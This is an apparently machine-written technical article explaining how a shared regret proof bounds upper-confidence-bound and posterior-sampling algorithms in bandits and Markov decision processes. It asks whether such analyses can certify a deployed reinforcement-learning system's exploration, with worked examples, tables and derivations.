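# Upper confidence bounds, posterior sampling, and whether one regret analysis can certify how much a deployed reinforcement-learning system explores

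## What are regret, upper confidence bounds and posterior sampling?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. It observes the results of only the actions it takes. If it always takes the action that looks best so far (exploitation), it may never find a better one. If it tries other actions to learn about them (exploration), it loses reward whenever they turn out to be worse. Upper confidence bounds and posterior sampling are two standard rules for balancing exploration and exploitation, and both are usually judged by regret, the expected reward lost while learning.

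### The bandit problem and regret

In the simplest setting, the bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among A actions whose average rewards are unknown, and its choices do not change the situation it faces later. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, so much of the literature calls the actions "arms". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website that picks a banner advertisement for each visitor and counts a click as a success.

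Suppose a system can choose among ten actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Action 1 has an average reward of 0.6 and the other nine average 0.5, but the system doesn't know these averages. An action's gap is the difference between its average reward and the best action's, so each of the other nine has a gap of 0.1. This is a hard case because the rewards are noisy and the gaps are small. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) used a nearly identical one, with one action at 0.55 and nine at 0.45, as a difficult test for the same reasons.

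Write θ for the environment (in the example, the list of ten averages), μ_a for the average reward of action a, μ⋆ for the highest average, Δ_a for the gap, a_t for the action in round t and N_a(T) for the number of times the system takes action a in T rounds. Regret is then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\mu^{\star}-\mu_{a_t}\mid\theta\right]=\sum_{a}\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[N_a(T)\mid\theta\right].$$

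The second form multiplies each action's gap by the expected number of times the system chooses that action. Over 1,000 rounds of the example, a system that picks at random has a regret of 90, and one that chooses the same inferior action every round has a regret of 100. Each choice of an inferior action adds 0.1 to the regret, even in a round where that action yields a reward.

Since θ is unknown, a guarantee has to say which environments it covers. Worst-case regret takes the highest value over a stated class Θ of environments, while Bayesian regret takes the average over a prior, the probabilities given to possible environments before any data:

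$$\mathrm{WorstCase}(T)=\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathrm{Regret}(T,\theta),\qquad \mathrm{Bayes}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{prior}}\left[\mathrm{Regret}(T,\theta)\right].$$

Bayesian regret and worst-case regret can differ greatly. Suppose a system takes action 1 in every round and never learns anything, and the prior gives probability 0.99 to action 1 being the best of the ten and shares the rest among the others. Over 1,000 rounds, the system's Bayesian regret is 1, which looks excellent, but its worst-case regret is 100, the highest possible in this example. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, defend Bayesian regret as a practically relevant measure and note that it can differ much from the worst case only if regret varies much from one environment to another, as it does here.

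### Two rules, one set of data

The greedy rule, which estimates each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest estimate, can get stuck on an inferior action. In an example from Russo and colleagues, three actions succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A greedy system that happens to try the worst one first and gets two successes will keep taking it, because its estimate settles near 0.7 while the untried actions stay at their starting estimate of 0.5. A common fix is to choose at random in a fixed fraction of rounds. This gets the system unstuck, but the random rounds try actions that are almost certainly bad as often as actions about which little is known.

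An upper confidence bound (UCB) is the highest value of an action's average reward that the data leave plausible, and a UCB algorithm takes the action for which this bound is largest. An action can therefore win a round in two ways, by having paid well or by having few trials. Auer and colleagues introduced the best-known version, UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Take each action once.
2. After t rounds, compute for every action the index $\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{2\ln t/N_a}$, where $\hat\mu_a$ is its average reward so far and $N_a$ the number of times the system has taken it.
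3. Take the action with the highest index, update its average and count, and go back to step 2.

The added term, or bonus, comes from a standard inequality for averages of bounded random variables. For any given number of trials, the chance that the observed average falls short of the true one by more than the bonus is at most t⁻⁴. The bonus shrinks as an action is tried more often and grows very slowly while it is not tried, so UCB1 never permanently rules out an action. UCB1's regret grows with the logarithm of T, which a 1985 result of Lai and Robbins shows is the slowest possible rate.

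Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, goes back to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible environments, and updates it with data to get a posterior. In each round it draws one environment from the posterior and takes the action that would be best there. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual choice is a Beta distribution for each action. Beta(α, β) is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with mean α/(α+β), and it narrows as α+β grows.

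1. Give every action the distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats all averages between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) uses the same start.
2. In each round, draw one number from each action's distribution.
3. Take the action with the highest draw. If it pays 1, add 1 to its α; if it pays 0, add 1 to its β. Go back to step 2.

Each number drawn is a plausible average reward, not a simulated reward of 0 or 1. Russo and colleagues report that people often confuse the two.

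Both rules now receive the same invented log of 100 rounds. Action 1 is truly the best, but action 2 looks better because of lucky rewards. Action 3 has been tried only four times, and actions 4 to 10 have been tried eight times each.

| Action | Trials | Successes | Average | UCB1 index | Posterior | Draw this round | Chance that posterior sampling takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 1.23 | Beta(12, 10) | 0.61 | 0.07 |
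| 2 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.28 | Beta(13, 9) | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.02 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 4 to 10, each | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.57 | Beta(5, 5) | highest: 0.71, action 8 | 0.09 |

UCB1 takes action 3. Its average of 0.50 is unremarkable, but its bonus is √(2 ln 100 / 4) ≈ 1.52, against 0.68 for actions 1 and 2. Every index in the table is above 1, the highest possible average of 0s and 1s, so the indices are useless as bounds at this stage and only their order matters. (If UCB1 had chosen all the earlier actions, it would have tried action 3 more often.) UCB1 will take action 3 again in the next round whether the reward is 0 or 1.

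Posterior sampling takes action 8 because its draw of 0.71 was the highest. If action 8 yields a reward, its posterior becomes Beta(6, 5), and otherwise Beta(5, 6). Fresh draws could easily have favored another action, and the last column gives each action's chance of being chosen. This chance equals the probability, given the data, that the action is the best. So early on, the rule chooses almost evenly among the ten actions, and with more data it becomes selective. Russo and colleagues consider three actions with posteriors Beta(600, 400), Beta(400, 600) and Beta(4, 6), and find chances of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third actions have the same mean, but the third is still chosen sometimes because it has barely been tested.

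An auditor with the log and a fixed tie-breaking rule can determine UCB1's next action exactly, but for posterior sampling can determine only the probability of each action.

### When actions change the situation

In most of reinforcement learning, an action also affects what comes next. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with S states and A actions, where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Interaction often runs in episodes of H steps, each with a fresh start. A policy assigns an action to every state and step, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode. Regret over n episodes is the sum, over those episodes, of the optimal policy's value minus the value of the policy in use. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) keeps a posterior over the whole MDP. At the start of each episode it draws one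 MDP from the posterior, computes the optimal policy for that MDP, follows it for all H steps, and then updates the posterior. Strens proposed the method in 2000 as a heuristic, and *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave the first regret bounds for it. Keeping one draw for the whole episode lets the system carry out a plan of several steps towards a part of the MDP it knows little about, whereas with a new draw at every step it could abandon the plan halfway. With a single state and H = 1, PSRL is posterior sampling for a bandit.

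### What "how much it explores" can mean

Regret measures the reward a system loses while learning. How much the system explores is a different quantity, and it has no agreed measure. According to *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* (2020), researchers rarely assess exploration in a way that does not depend on the algorithm. People who say that a system explores a lot may mean any of three things.

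They may mean frequency, the share of rounds in which the system takes an action it does not currently rate best. In the log above, action 2 has the highest estimate, so every round in which the system takes a different action counts.

How much a system explores may mean how random its choices are, which is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p_a ln p_a, where p_a is the probability of taking action a. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and ln A when all A actions are equally likely. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) converts entropy H into an "effective number of actions", e^H, and treats the uniform policy as maximal exploration. For language models, *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) averages entropy over the tokens, or word fragments, of a response.

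They may also mean learning, which is how much the new data change the system's beliefs. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the standard formalisation, information gain. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the beliefs after an observation and the beliefs before it.

In the next round of the invented log, which rule explores more depends on the measure used. The table includes a uniformly random choice for comparison, and the information gain for all three rules is computed from the Beta posteriors.

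| Next round | UCB1 | Posterior sampling | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: chance of not taking action 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Randomness: entropy (maximum 2.30) | 0 | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| Learning: expected information gain | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

Measured by frequency or learning, UCB1 explores the most, but measured by randomness it doesn't explore at all, so an overseer who watched only entropy would conclude that it had stopped exploring.

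Experiments show the same separation. *CIG* (2026) compared exploration methods on six small grid-world tasks and found that entropy, measured as the spread of states visited, did not predict success. Its own method, which steers towards areas where the system's model of the environment is uncertain, had lower entropy than two competing methods on all six tasks and the most successes on five. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), two artificial agents with comparable entropy differed in information gain. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found randomness without learning in two set-ups of GPT-4, now an old model. In a bandit problem, both were still spreading their choices almost evenly up to round 200, which reduced their reward. That result makes it hard to justify calling the uniform policy maximal exploration.

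Not everything a system can learn is useful. For example, telling apart two inferior actions with rewards of 0.50 and 0.49 gives the system information but no reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a quantity that measures only reward-directed exploration, and shows that this quantity falls to zero exactly when the system learns to act optimally throughout its class of environments.

### What a certificate must contain

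A certificate is a statement about a system's behaviour that another party can check. It needs a claim precise enough to be false, the assumptions under which the claim holds, an error probability δ, and a procedure for checking. A certificate for the ten-action system might read: "With probability 0.99, the system will take an action other than its highest-rated one at most 500 times in the next 10,000 rounds, provided that average rewards do not change. This can be checked by recomputing the ratings from the log and counting those actions." The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows that the claim must be based on a specific meaning of exploration. This claim covers only the frequency of exploration, not randomness or learning.

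*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea for reward. Before each episode, its algorithms output a number ε as an upper bound on how far the policy about to run falls short of the optimal one. With probability at least 1 − δ, these bounds hold in all episodes at once. The numbers must also become small over time, because otherwise an algorithm could output the largest possible loss in every episode and always be right.

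Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability, advises practitioners to verify a bound's assumptions before relying on it, and warns that applying a theorem for linear models to arbitrary neural-network features can produce misleading confidence. An auditor can use a log to count departures from the highest-rated action, but cannot calculate regret from it, because regret compares the system with the best action, whose true average reward nobody observes.

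Nearly the same proof bounds the regret of UCB algorithms and posterior sampling. Can it be used to certify how much a deployed reinforcement-learning system explores, and if it isn't enough on its own, what has to be added?

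## How does one proof bound the regret of both methods?

The proof uses upper confidence bounds for both methods. A UCB algorithm computes these bounds in every round and uses them to choose its action. Posterior sampling never computes them, but they can still be defined for the analysis, and Russo and Van Roy showed that the regret of posterior sampling then decomposes in almost the same way as that of a UCB algorithm.

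### Splitting up the regret of one round

Let a⋆ be the best action, and let U_t(a) be a bound for action a that depends only on the data from before round t. The regret in round t is μ⋆ − μ_{a_t}. Adding and subtracting the bounds of the best action and the chosen action gives an identity that holds for every algorithm:

$$\mu^{\star}-\mu_{a_t}=\underbrace{\mu^{\star}-U_t(a^{\star})}_{\text{shortfall}}+\underbrace{U_t(a^{\star})-U_t(a_t)}_{\text{difference in bounds}}+\underbrace{U_t(a_t)-\mu_{a_t}}_{\text{excess}}.$$

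The shortfall is positive only if the best action's bound is below its true average. The excess is how far the chosen action's bound exceeds its true average, and it tends to shrink as the system tries that action more often. The difference in bounds drops out of the analysis of both methods, but for different reasons.

A UCB algorithm takes the action with the largest bound, so U_t(a⋆) can't exceed U_t(a_t). The difference in bounds is therefore zero or negative, and dropping it gives

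$$\mu^{\star}-\mu_{a_t}\le\left[\mu^{\star}-U_t(a^{\star})\right]+\left[U_t(a_t)-\mu_{a_t}\right].$$

This step relies only on the rule for choosing actions, so it is valid even if the bounds are wrong. The next step uses optimism. If the upper bound for the best action is at least its true average, the shortfall is also zero or negative, so the regret in that round is at most the excess. If a lower confidence bound L_t(a_t) also holds, the excess is at most the width of the confidence interval, U_t(a_t) − L_t(a_t). So a UCB algorithm can lose a lot in a round only if it is very uncertain about the action it takes.

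In the 100-round log of the ten-action example, UCB1 takes action 3, which has an index of 2.02 and a true average of 0.5. The best action, action 1, has an index of 1.23 and a true average of 0.6. The true regret of 0.1 is the sum of the shortfall (0.6 − 1.23 = −0.63), the difference in bounds (1.23 − 2.02 = −0.79) and the excess (2.02 − 0.5 = 1.52). The proof drops the two negative terms, which leaves 1.52 as an upper bound on the regret.

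Posterior sampling often takes an action whose bound is not the largest, so the difference in bounds can be positive. On average, however, it is zero. Write H_t for the history, meaning all the data from before round t. Given this history, the chance that posterior sampling takes an action equals the probability that the action is the best, and the bounds are fixed numbers. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[U_t(a_t)\mid H_t]=\sum_a P(a_t=a\mid H_t)\,U_t(a)=\sum_a P(a^{\star}=a\mid H_t)\,U_t(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_t(a^{\star})\mid H_t].$$

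Taking averages in the identity then gives an equality where UCB had an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu^{\star}-\mu_{a_t}]=\mathbb{E}[\mu^{\star}-U_t(a^{\star})]+\mathbb{E}[U_t(a_t)-\mu_{a_t}].$$

The argument needs a correct prior and exact sampling only when it swaps P(a_t = a | H_t) for P(a⋆ = a | H_t). The posterior gives the true probabilities for a⋆ only if the real environment comes from the prior, and a_t follows those probabilities only if the system samples exactly from the posterior. The swap does not use optimism, which, as with UCB, matters only for removing the shortfall.

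In the log, the index of the action that posterior sampling takes averages about 1.57, weighted by each action's chance of being chosen. Under the uniform prior, the index of the best action has the same average, because each action's chance of being best equals its chance of being chosen. The two values can differ in a particular environment. If action 3 were the best, the best action's index would be 2.02, and shortfall plus excess would understate the round's expected regret by 0.45. If action 1 were the best, they would overstate it by 0.34. These errors cancel only when averaged over environments, weighted by each environment's posterior probability.

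*Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) compares the two results. The UCB inequality holds on every run and in every environment, while the posterior sampling result holds only in expectation under the prior. The same matching argument works for PSRL, with the sampled MDP and the real one in place of the two actions.

### Adding up the rounds

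Getting a regret bound requires choosing confidence bounds and summing the remaining terms over all T rounds. Russo and Van Roy do this for A actions with rewards between 0 and 1, without assuming that the actions are independent or that the rewards are binary. The steps below are for T larger than A.

1. **Choose the intervals.** Around each action's average reward so far, put an interval of radius √((2 + 6 ln T)/N_a), where N_a is the number of earlier trials, and cut it off at 0 and 1. An untried action gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.
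2. **Show that they hold.** For each action, the interval contains the true average in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The standard inequality for a fixed number of trials is not enough, because the algorithm decides how often to try an action in the light of earlier rewards. The authors use a stronger inequality from work on linear bandits, and the constants 2 and 6 come from there.
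3. **Charge for failures.** The chance that any of the A intervals ever fails is at most A/T. A failure adds at most 1 per round, or T in total, so failures add at most A to the expected regret.
4. **Add up the widths for each action.** The first trial of each action has a width of at most 1, which adds A over all actions. After k trials, the width is at most 2√((2 + 6 ln T)/k). Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m is at most 2√m, the later trials of action a add at most 4√((2 + 6 ln T) N_a(T)).
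5. **Add up the actions.** The counts N_a(T) sum to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when all the counts are equal. It is therefore at most √(AT).

The result is

$$\mathrm{Bayes}(T)\le 2A+4\sqrt{AT\,(2+6\ln T)}.$$

The prior does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound for posterior sampling holds under any prior, as long as the environment is drawn from that prior and the algorithm uses it. For a UCB algorithm that acts on the same intervals, the calculation gives the same bound in every environment.

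With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 9,590. The largest possible loss is 10,000, so the theorem rules out almost nothing, and below roughly 9,100 rounds it rules out nothing. At 1,000,000 rounds the bound is about 116,600, or 0.12 per round, which is a real restriction if gaps can be as large as 1. But the gaps in the ten-action example are only 0.1, so a system that never took the best action would lose 100,000 over a million rounds, which is still within the bound.

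The bound is loose partly because it counts interval widths instead of losses. A system that takes the best action in all 10,000 rounds has no regret, yet step 4 adds about 3,000 to its bound for the remaining width of that action's interval. Step 5 then assumes that the system tries all ten actions equally often, which a system that learns will not do.

### Whose confidence bounds?

A UCB algorithm's guarantee depends on the bounds it uses. For posterior sampling, the equality holds for every choice of U_t, so its guarantee follows from the best bounds anyone can construct, including bounds discovered after the system was built.

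With T = 10,000, the intervals from the proof give an action that averages 0.5 an upper bound of 1 until it has been tried 230 times. A UCB algorithm using these bounds would spend its first couple of thousand rounds choosing among tied actions. Posterior sampling has the same guarantee but never goes through this phase of choosing among ties.

Bubeck and Liu (2013) used this freedom in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, keeping the decomposition but inserting the tighter bounds of a UCB algorithm called MOSS. Its bonus is √(ln(T/(A N_a))/N_a), which falls to zero once an action has had T/A trials. These bounds are not always optimistic, so the proof allows the best action's bound to fall below its true mean by up to 6√(A/T) on average, which is 0.19 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds, and includes this shortfall in the regret total. The Bayesian regret is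 then at most 14√(AT) for any prior, with no logarithmic factor. For ten actions, that is about 4,430 at 10,000 rounds and 44,300 at 1,000,000.

So a better analysis cut the regret bound for posterior sampling by more than half without changing the actions it takes. To get MOSS's guarantee, a UCB algorithm would have to switch to MOSS's bonuses and so explore differently. With posterior sampling, a new theorem can improve a deployed system's certificate without a change to the system, which is convenient for anyone who wants to certify it. The bound also calls for caution, because its size depends on how good the analysis is as well as on how the system behaves.

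A better guarantee is not the same as better performance. Russo and Van Roy simulated a problem with 100 actions whose average rewards depended linearly on ten unknown numbers, and averaged the regret over 5,000 trials of 1,000 rounds:

| Algorithm | Average regret |
|---|---|
| UCB with bounds from a general theory of linear models | 339.7 |
| UCB with bounds from a theory of Gaussian models | 198.7 |
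| Posterior sampling | 97.5 |
| UCB with a bonus tuned by trial and error | 68.9 |

The two theory-based algorithms were given favourable parameters, and one was even given the true length of the unknown vector. Posterior sampling still beat both by a wide margin, which supports the paper's claim that published confidence bounds are too loose to act on. The tuned UCB algorithm did beat posterior sampling, but no proof supported its bonus, and tuning it required knowing the number of rounds. The decomposition explains why loose bounds don't hurt posterior sampling, but it doesn't imply that posterior sampling does as well as a UCB algorithm with ideal bounds.

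### Related actions and the eluder dimension

A bound that grows with the number of actions is of little use when there are millions of them. In many problems, though, trying one action also gives information about others. A shop that learns how customers respond to a price of 10 euros also learns something about how they would respond to 11 euros.

To handle such cases, Russo and Van Roy assume a known class of possible reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every action. After each round they find the function with the best least-squares fit to the data, and keep every function whose predictions for the actions tried so far are close to the best fit's predictions. The width at an action is the largest difference between the average rewards that any two of the kept functions assign to it. The decomposition applies as before, so they still have to bound the sum of the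 widths at the chosen actions.

How fast the widths shrink depends on how long a sequence of actions can keep revealing something new. An action is ε-dependent on earlier actions if any two functions in the class that nearly agree on the earlier ones (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) also differ by at most ε on the new one. Otherwise it is ε-independent. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is ε′-independent of those before it, for some fixed ε′ of at least ε. The name comes from the example of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time, and the dimension corresponds to how long she can do this.

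The proof works by counting the rounds in which the width exceeds ε. Here d_E is the eluder dimension and β is the squared radius of the set of remaining functions.

- If the width at the chosen action exceeds ε, two remaining functions disagree about it by more than ε. Since both fit the earlier data, the action can be ε-dependent on fewer than 4β/ε² separate groups of earlier actions.
- In any sequence of τ actions, some action is ε-dependent on at least τ/d_E − 1 separate groups of its predecessors.

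Both statements can be true only if τ is at most (4β/ε² + 1)d_E, which limits the number of rounds with large widths. Summing over all values of ε gives a regret bound of order √(d_E · ln N · T), up to a logarithmic factor, and the number of actions no longer appears in it. Here N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely, and ln N reflects the risk of overfitting.

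Suppose exactly one of n actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Each failure rules out only the action just tried, so the eluder dimension is n and regret grows in proportion to n. Predicting rewards is easy, because a constant prediction of 0 is wrong for only one action, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of prediction difficulty, is 1. So even when a model predicts rewards accurately for most actions, finding the best action may take a long search.

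In the linear case, each action has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Trying one action narrows the interval for every action whose feature vector is not at right angles to its own. The eluder dimension is of order d ln(1/ε), and the regret of both methods is of order d√T ln T, however many actions there are. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of ln T. The constants are again large. For ten features, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1 and ε = 1/10,000, the explicit formula in Russo and Van Roy gives an upper bound of about 990 on the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension never exceeds the number of actions, so this bound helps only when there are about a thousand actions or more.

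### One condition for many UCB proofs

The bounds so far grow with √T and hold for gaps of any size. UCB1's logarithmic regret comes from a different kind of proof, which uses the gaps. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, December 2025) reduces many proofs of this kind to a single condition. For each action, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated average must stay within a radius r(m) of the true average for every number of trials m up to T, and the radius must shrink roughly like √(ln(1/δ)/m).

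The rest of the argument involves no probability. After m₀ trials of an inferior action, where m₀ is of order ln(1/δ)/Δ_a², its radius has fallen to a quarter of its gap. From then on, the action can have the highest index only if its own estimate, or that of the best action, is off by at least a quarter of the gap. It can't have the highest index while all the estimates stay within their radii. With δ = 1/(AT), the algorithm takes each inferior action at most m₀ + 1 times on average, so its regret is of order Σ ln T/Δ_a, summed over the inferior actions.

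The theorem covers UCB1, a version that also estimates the variance of rewards, and linear and Gaussian-process versions with finitely many actions. It limits how often the algorithm takes each inferior action, which describes exploration more directly than a limit on total regret does. With Krishnamurthy's constants, m₀ in the ten-action example is still about 36,800 for T = 10,000, more than the number of rounds. For T = 1,000,000 it is about 51,600, which limits regret to about 46,400. These figures are somewhat too low, because the paper cites Hoeffding's inequality for the radius of ordinary UCB, and that inequality covers only one number of trials at a time. Covering all of them at once requires a larger radius.

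The theorem does not cover posterior sampling. Krishnamurthy extends it to algorithms that add random noise to their indices, provided that with high probability all the noise over the T rounds stays below a limit that shrinks to zero as T grows. A posterior draw can be seen as the posterior mean plus noise, but this noise is large for a rarely tried action. In the log, the posterior of action 3 has a standard deviation of 0.19, almost twice the gap. Krishnamurthy concludes that regret guarantees for posterior sampling need further probabilistic arguments. Even for UCB, the theorem does not cover bounds that don't depend on the gaps, such as 2A + 4√(AT(2 + 6 ln T)). Russo and Van Roy's decomposition covers both methods, but for posterior sampling it bounds only the average regret over the prior, whereas Krishnamurthy's guarantee for UCB holds in each fixed environment.

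### A proof without confidence bounds

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, gave a second proof for posterior sampling that needs no confidence bounds. It relates the regret in a round to what the system learns in that round about which action is best. The information ratio is

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret in round }t)^2}{\text{expected information gained about }a^{\star}\text{ in round }t},$$

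where both expectations are taken under the current posterior. Information here means the expected fall in the entropy of a⋆, the uncertainty about which action is best.

If the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, the system can lose much in a round only if it also expects to learn much. The total amount it can learn is limited, because the entropy of a⋆ starts at H(a⋆) and can't fall below zero. Summing over the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

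$$\mathrm{Bayes}(T)\le\sqrt{\Gamma\,H(a^{\star})\,T}.$$

It remains to bound the ratio. Let p_a be the current probability that action a is best, and let g_a be how much a's expected reward would rise if we learned that a is best. Posterior sampling takes each action with probability p_a, so its expected regret is Σ p_a g_a. If learning which action is best would greatly change a's expected reward, then we must also learn a lot about which action is best by observing a reward from a. Specifically, Pinsker's inequality implies that the information gain is at least 2Σ p_a² g_a². By Cauchy–Schwarz, (Σ p_a g_a)² is at most A·Σ p_a² g_a², so the ratio is at most A/2. For linear models with d features, it is at most d/2. If the system sees the rewards of all actions in every round, the ratio is at most 1/2.

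This proof gives much smaller numbers. With ten actions that are equally likely to be the best, H(a⋆) is ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

| Limits on Bayesian regret, ten actions | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At most, by confidence bounds (Russo and Van Roy) | 9,590 | 116,600 |
| At most, by tighter confidence bounds (Bubeck and Liu) | 4,430 | 44,300 |
| At most, by the information ratio (Russo and Van Roy) | 339 | 3,390 |
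| At least, for every algorithm under some prior (√(AT)/20, cited by Bubeck and Liu) | 16 | 158 |

The information-ratio bound can contain a factor of √(ln A), so Bubeck and Liu's bound is the smallest of the three upper bounds when A is large enough. Because Bubeck and Liu's bound has a constant of 14, this requires more than e³⁹² actions.

The information-ratio bound also takes the prior into account. Under the earlier prior, which gives action 1 a probability of 0.99 and shares the rest equally, the entropy is 0.078 and the bound for 10,000 rounds falls from 339 to 62. If the system could see every action's reward in every round, and so had no need to explore, the bound with equal probabilities would be 107. But the proof depends even more heavily than the decomposition on the match between the chance of taking an action and the probability that it is the best, because it uses this match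 for both the regret and the information. The bounds apply to regret averaged over the prior, which has to be correct.

### Posterior sampling as an optimisation problem

Both proofs show that posterior sampling has low regret on average, but neither says what it is optimising when it chooses an action. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, give an answer for two actions. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the unknown average rewards and x the expected reward of the next round. Then x lies between the two posterior means, and a higher x means more exploitation. Posterior sampling's choice probabilities are exactly those that minimise

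$$\left(\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)]-x\right)^2+\nu x,\qquad \nu=\mathrm{Cov}\left(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\right).$$

The squared part is the square of the round's expected regret and favours the action that looks better. The part with ν penalises this greedy choice. The covariance ν is large when it is unclear which action is better and the wrong choice would cause large regret, so posterior sampling explores in proportion to its uncertainty.

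Qu and colleagues compare posterior sampling with the policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regrets over infinitely many rounds, which they compute by dynamic programming. That policy has the same form but a different ν, which measures the conflict between earning reward and learning. The two differ when there is uncertainty but no conflict. In one example, action 1 has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, and action 2 has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Action 1 is better for both reward and learning, but posterior sampling takes action 2 with probability 0.42, even though action 2's value is already almost certain. In simulations with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, the computed policy had about 30% less regret than posterior sampling after 20 rounds.

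Even when there are more than two actions, the computed policy never needs to randomise over more than two in a round. Posterior sampling gives a positive probability to every action that might still be the best, which in the log means all ten. Some of its exploration is therefore unnecessary even for keeping regret low. This is consistent with the bound on the information ratio, which limits how much regret posterior sampling incurs for what it learns but doesn't imply that it learns with as little regret as possible.

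The optimisation account is the weaker of the two explanations of why posterior sampling works. With two actions, any rule can be written in this form with a suitable ν, even a uniformly random choice, so the form alone can't explain low regret. The informative part is that posterior sampling's ν is a simple measure of uncertainty and must be exactly the right size. Multiplying ν by any constant other than 1 makes the system commit permanently, under some prior, to one action while the other may be better. Qu and colleagues themselves rely on the information-ratio bound to show that the total squared regret of posterior sampling is finite, which gives regret of order √T.

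## Does the shared proof carry over from bandits to reinforcement learning?

The matching argument for posterior sampling carries over to Markov decision processes almost unchanged. Adding up the errors is much harder than in bandits, because a wrong belief about one state also distorts the value of every state that leads to it. The first proof that plain posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) achieves the best possible regret rate appeared in September 2026, 13 years after the first regret bound for PSRL.

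### One policy in two MDPs

Write M⋆ for the true MDP, M_k for the one that PSRL draws before episode k, and π_k for the optimal policy of M_k, which the system follows during that episode. Let V(π, M) be the expected total reward of policy π over an episode in M, and V⋆(M) the value of M's optimal policy. Since V⋆(M_k) equals V(π_k, M_k), the regret of the episode splits into two brackets:

$$V^{\star}(M^{\star})-V(\pi_k,M^{\star})=\left[V^{\star}(M^{\star})-V^{\star}(M_k)\right]+\left[V(\pi_k,M_k)-V(\pi_k,M^{\star})\right].$$

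Given the history, M⋆ and M_k have the same distribution, so the difference between their optimal values averages zero. An optimistic algorithm instead takes as M_k the most favourable MDP in a confidence set, so the optimal value of M⋆ is no higher than that of M_k whenever the set contains M⋆. In both cases, the rest of the analysis doesn't need the true optimal policy. Osband and colleagues stress how much this helps, since nobody observes that policy. The remaining term is the difference between the values of one known policy in M_k and in M⋆, where the system runs it.

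This remaining difference is a sum of one-step errors along the path that the system takes in the true MDP:

$$V(\pi_k,M_k)-V(\pi_k,M^{\star})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(r_k-r^{\star}\right)+\left(P_k-P^{\star}\right)V_{k,h+1}\right].$$

Here, for the state and action at step h, r is the average reward and P is the set of next-state probabilities. V_{k,h+1} lists the values of the possible next states in the sampled MDP, and PV is the average of V under P.

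For example, an episode might have two steps and a single action. The first step leads to a good state with probability 0.5, and the good state gives a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0. In the sampled MDP, the probability is 0.7 and the reward is 0.8, so the episode's value is 0.56, compared with a true value of 0.50. The transition error at the first step contributes (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.16. The reward error of −0.2 applies only in the half of episodes that reach the good state, so it contributes −0.10. The two contributions add up to the difference of 0.06.

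Errors therefore matter only where the system goes, and each visit brings data that reduce the error there. The same counting as in the bandit proof then works, with SA state-action pairs in place of A actions, or SAH combinations of state, action and step if rewards and transitions can differ from step to step.

### When an optimistic proof transfers

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives a general condition under which the regret proof for an optimistic algorithm also applies to posterior sampling (PSRL). Before each episode, the optimistic algorithm must build a confidence set of MDPs from past data alone, then act on the most favourable MDP in the set. Its proof must show that the set contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the errors within the set add up to at most f, whatever states the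 system visits. With δ set to 1/T, PSRL's Bayesian regret over T = Hn steps is then at most 2f + 2.

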